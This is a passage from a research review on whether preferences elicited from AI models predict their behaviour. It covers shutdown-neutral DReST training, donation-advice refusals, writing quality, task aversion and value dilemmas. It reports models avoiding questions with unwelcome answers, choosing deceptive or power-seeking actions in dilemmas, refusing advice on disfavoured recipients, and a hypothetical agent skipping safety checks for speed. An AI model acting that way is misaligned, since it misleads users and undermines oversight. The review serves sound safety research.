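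The evidence suggests that DReST does more than make every choice noisier. Most of the randomness remained when the researchers held the order of the options fixed, so position bias doesn't explain it. When one option was better on every count, the DReST models still chose it in at least 92% of answers. Noise can also only pull a rate towards 50%, whereas Qwen3-14B ended below that, at 45%. This last argument applies only to Qwen and, barely, Granite. For the other two models, the evidence is that paying rates fell further than general noise would predict. The researchers couldn't compare DReST with an equally random alternative, because raising the decoding temperature of the untrained Qwen model never made it as random as DReST did.

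Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer histories are often better because the agent gets more done, and that a neutral agent gives up this advantage. In the grid with the two coins, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time and a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Both agents would still have a usefulness score of 1, because the score compares an agent only with the best it could do at the length it chose.

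Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They expect the loss to be smaller outside such grids, where the agent can't simply choose how long its history is and a neutral agent should work roughly as if it couldn't influence when it is shut down. They haven't yet measured how much a neutral agent gets done overall.

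## Checking whether the predictions hold in other tasks

The easiest test of the checking agent's fitted weights is a new menu of the same kind, such as 24 minutes for skipping two checks. A harder test keeps the objectives but changes the kind of choice, for example by asking the agent to recommend one of two release plans, one faster and one with more checks. In the hardest test, the agent gets an ordinary job with a deadline, without being offered a choice, and we count the checks it leaves out.

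We can use the weights to make a prediction in each case. If skipping a check saves 12 minutes, we predict that the agent will skip it 55% of the time at temperature 1. In the ordinary job, this assumes that the agent notices it could skip the check and weighs that option as it would a written offer. An agent that follows a routine may run every check, even if we measured its weights correctly.

Most of the successful predictions so far were for new menus of options. A new kind of choice alone can make a prediction fail. For example, Abels and colleagues found models that were generous in elicitation tests but selfish in games.

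### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ran both of the harder tests on five unnamed frontier models. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in every pair of 72 possible recipients of a donation, and converted the answers into Elo ratings. Elo ratings are softmax values on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the model prefers the higher-rated recipient.

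In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The models tended to recommend the recipients they preferred, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

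The pairwise advice task was only a fairly small change, because it kept the same recipients and two-option format. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Rank correlations don't measure temperature, so we can use them to forecast which recipient a model will usually recommend, but not how often it will do so.

Refusals are closer to behaviour that nobody presented as a choice. The models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers counted how many attempts each answer took, up to a limit of 100. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models nearly always called giving a personal decision when they refused to advise on their favourite recipients, but did so in only 51–61% of refusals involving their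 least favourite.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. In one experiment, a user in a competition needed help with yes-or-no questions about a text, and correct answers would send prize money to one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one showed some evidence of the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. One of the positive correlations was 0.64, but that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

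Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small one. For each model, they compared five favourite recipients with five least favourite ones and ran each task five times per recipient. Each group of recipients therefore had 1,325 runs on the 53 search tasks and 400 on the 16 hacking tasks. With that many runs, the standard error of the difference between groups could be as large as 1.9 percentage points on the search tasks and 3.5 on the hacking tasks, so an effect as small as the one on the yes-or-no questions would be too small to detect.

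### Offering models outcomes they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested more directly whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and various numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

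The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, compared each pair of texts in both orders, and the majority decided which text was better.

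The table also includes comparisons that the researchers ran to check whether the prompt could affect quality at all. Ties are left out.

| Difference between the prompts | Side whose wins count | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea for maximum effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
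| High-ranked outcome, or the no-plea prompt from the first row | High-ranked | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while promising a high-ranked outcome clearly improved it in none. The plea also made the texts longer and their vocabulary richer, but the promises had almost no effect on either.

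### Why the promises had no visible effect

Zhou and Ackerman favour the simplest explanation, which is that the models don't want the outcomes they choose, at least not in a way that affects their work.

Another possibility is that the models didn't believe the promise. When a commenter raised this about Ackerman's post on the study, *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes did change the writing when they appeared in the same kind of prompt. Ackerman added that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning and much more often treated the offer as real. The written reasoning is reasonable evidence that they believed the promise, though the main experiment had reasoning switched off. The effect of the harmful outcomes is weaker evidence, because one of them was research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, and a model trained to avoid that subject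 might write worse whether or not it believed the promise.

The models may also have been doing their best already. This is unlikely for the writing tasks, because pleading with the models to try harder improved texts that a high-ranked outcome did not improve. But it may well be true of standard tests. Ackerman reports that even the strongest effort prompt the researchers could devise didn't raise scores on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming. A test can't reveal motivation if prompting for more effort doesn't change the scores, and the same problem may have affected Slama and colleagues' experiments.

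Finally, the effect may exist but be too small to detect. The average utility gap between the paired outcomes was 2.18. Suppose a model expects trying harder to raise its chance of winning a real prize by 10 percentage points. Trying harder is then worth about 0.22 more for the high-ranked outcome than for the low-ranked one. If one unit of utility adds one unit of log-odds, and the model tries hard half the time for the low-ranked outcome, it tries hard 55% of the time for the high-ranked one. If trying hard helps as much as the effort plea, which won 77% of comparisons, the high-ranked side should win about 51.5%, well inside the measured interval.

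This hypothetical model's win rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra unit of utility. Zhou and Ackerman looked for such a rise, and their adjusted estimate was also 0.7, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. So the experiment can't distinguish a weakly motivated model from an unmotivated one. It can rule out stronger motivation. If the model believed that its effort alone decided the outcome, the same calculation would give a win rate of about 61%. (If the models' choices between outcomes were less noisy than I have assumed, each unit of utility would count for more, and the lack of an effect would be harder to explain away.)

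The judges also called more than half of the pairs ties, leaving 3,865 decided comparisons out of 8,400. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would lower the 51.2% to about 50.6%.

The one sign of an effect was in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, where the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to the political policies and thinks the models wrote worse for policies they ranked low, as they did for harmful outcomes. They didn't write better for high-ranked policies than when given no outcome. Together with the refusals that Slama and colleagues counted, this suggests that a model's dislikes may be more useful than its likes for predicting its behaviour when it isn't choosing from a set of options.

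Whichever explanation is right, these utilities poorly predict the quality of a model's work. Ackerman also argues that preferences from paired choices are probably not a safety concern, even when they seem misaligned. That seems too strong, because Slama and colleagues found that similar preferences strongly affected advice. A model that values some nationalities above others could do harm when recommending who should receive aid, even if it writes equally good essays for everyone.

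### Making models do the work they choose

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, report results that seem to conflict with those of Zhou and Ackerman. They asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. When a model later had to choose between two tasks and carry one out, it was more likely to choose the one it had rated higher. Ratings given before a task correlated with the judged quality of the work at 0.33, and ratings given afterwards correlated with it at up to 0.41.

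However, these correlations compare different tasks, and Ackerman points out that a model's rating may partly be a prediction of how well it will do. A model that rates coding above counting to a billion, and does better at coding, may not be trying harder at it. Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the framing. Telling the model that its effort was pointless reliably lowered quality, while rewards and encouragement had mixed effects. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest.

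Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also made models do the work they chose. They tested 20 models from 10 providers. Each prompt showed two tasks and told the model to name its choice on the first line and then start work. They fitted a two-option softmax with a constant for position. The constant was essential because one model's position bias was 964 Elo points, so the odds of it choosing the first of two equally attractive work tasks were 257 to 1.

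In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the output would have been equally long. This difference was larger in more capable models, and the trend was strongest among models that always reason before answering.

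Another experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 artificial ones. The researchers made the artificial ones by letting models write about anything they liked, then having a language model invent questions that would elicit such texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the real categories. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements were consistently unpopular. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 Elo points, enough to predict the choice correctly 97% of the time. Two typical models' rankings of the categories had a correlation of 0.79.

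The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points, so a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, but a model might also avoid these questions because they are harder to answer tactfully.

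The third experiment used professional work tasks from nine industries. Scientific and technical work was the most popular and real estate the least. The models agreed less here, with a typical correlation of 0.53 between two models' rankings of the industries. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens, so the models only started the work, but the models didn't know about this limit when they chose.

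Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may stand in for other features of the tasks. Real estate tasks, for example, could be unpopular because they involve long documents. Models may also recognise that they are in an experiment. The researchers consider this less worrying than usual because the choice determines which task the model has to do. But we don't know whether that matters to a model. We could test this by offering the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the work and seeing whether the choices change.

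Even with that requirement, the model is still choosing from a menu. To test behaviour without a menu, we could give the models a single long sorting task and see whether those with the strongest aversion to tedium leave out more items. *Social Priors* (2026) adds an option to do neither task and sets its utility at zero. This helps forecast refusals, because a choice between two tasks shows only which one a model prefers, and the model might rather do neither.

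### Do a model's values predict risky behaviour?

Developers especially want to know whether choices in harmless tests can predict dangerous behaviour. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, wrote 3,000 dilemmas for this purpose. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has faked medical results, but exposing the fraud would stop trials that are helping dying patients. A language model labelled each possible action with the values that support it, such as truthfulness or care. Whenever the tested model chose an action, the researchers counted the values supporting it as beating those supporting the alternative. They used these wins to rank 16 values with Elo ratings.

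Asking models directly about their values gave very different rankings from the dilemmas. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both placed privacy 14th when asked, but first in the dilemmas. Over all 16 values, the correlations between the two rankings were −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions about habits specific to language models, such as agreeing too readily with users. The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions matched their behaviour only on wordiness.

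Chiu and colleagues found strong links between values and risky actions within the dilemmas. Actions supported by truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power than other actions, while creativity nearly tripled the risk. These figures are weak evidence that values predict behaviour, because both sides of the comparison come from the same choices. For example, choosing to lie rather than tell the truth lowers the rating of truthfulness and also counts as deception. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same collection of dilemmas, likewise calculates both a value ranking and a misalignment score from one set of choices, so neither can validate the other.

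A better test compares the rankings with behaviour outside the dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues did this for 28 models with published scores on HarmBench, a test of whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety on this test. Models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect higher tended to be safer (correlations of 0.40 to 0.51), while those that ranked care, learning or sustainability higher tended to be less safe (−0.48 to −0.55). A correlation of 0.51 means that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher privacy rating is also the safer one about two times in three.

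The correlation is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it doesn't predict what any one model will do. It also doesn't show that valuing privacy makes a model safer. Developers who carefully train their models to refuse misuse may take the same care in training them to protect personal data, and several of the 28 models come from the same developers.

The result of such a comparison can depend on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* used the same kind of dilemmas to compare how models say they rank values with the rankings their choices reveal. For Llama 3.1 405B, it reports a correlation of about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in every question. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about its values. When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero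 or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably bring its choices closer to that ranking.

### When new information changes the weights

A forecast can also fail because a change to the prompt affects more than we intended. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* Four models, including two versions of GPT-5, had to declare each patient ill or healthy, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then fitted a softmax with separate penalties for missing an illness, raising a false alarm and deferring.

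Suppose the fitted penalties are 10 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, and the model assigns a 20% probability to the patient being ill. The expected penalty is 2 for declaring the patient healthy, 0.8 for declaring them ill and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should usually defer. If we give it the true probability, 2%, the expected penalties become 0.2, 0.98 and 0.5, and it should usually declare the patient healthy.

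Yamin and colleagues used such calculations to predict how much two changes to the prompt would improve the models' decisions. One change told the model which costs to use. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, and most of the error arose because the models only partly adopted the new costs. The other change supplied the true probability of illness. The correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones.

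The forecasts failed because the fitted costs changed. With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, which gave it no new information. Part of the failure may come from the original data, because some models had deferred almost every time, and the other two costs are hard to estimate from such choices. When the researchers refitted the costs to choices made with the probability in the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.75, but a forecaster would have those choices only after the prompt had changed.

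### What to report with a prediction

These failures would be less dangerous if people who publish fitted weights also described how far they had tested them. For the checking agent, a report might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Menus fitted:** offers of 0 to 30 minutes for skipping one to three checks. There is no forecast for larger offers or for checks of a different kind.
- **Wordings tried:** ten descriptions of the offer, each in both orders, with and without the option to ask the user. The exchange rate ranged from 8 to 13 minutes per check.
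- **Error on a new kind of task:** in 400 ordinary jobs with no menu, the forecast was that the agent would skip 30% of checks. It skipped 12%.
- **Withdrawal:** the forecast no longer applies after further training, a change of tools, or new instructions about speed or safety.

The error on a new kind of task is meaningful only when compared with the error of simpler forecasts. On the logarithmic measure used earlier, a constant forecast of 30% scores −0.46 when the true rate is 12%. A coin flip scores −0.69, so the forecast contains some information. But using only the agent's average skip rate in ordinary jobs would score −0.37. That average is the better forecast for new jobs until the fitted weights score better than it does on them.

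The conditions for withdrawing the forecast should include a numerical limit as well as a list of changes, because nobody can list every change that matters. Suppose that after more work the forecast for ordinary jobs is still that the agent will skip a check 30% of the time, and we monitor one check in each of 100 separate jobs. If the forecast is right, there is about a 96% chance that the agent will skip between 21 and 39 of those checks. A count outside that range would be a reason to stop using the forecast and collect new choices, even if nothing about the agent seems to have changed.
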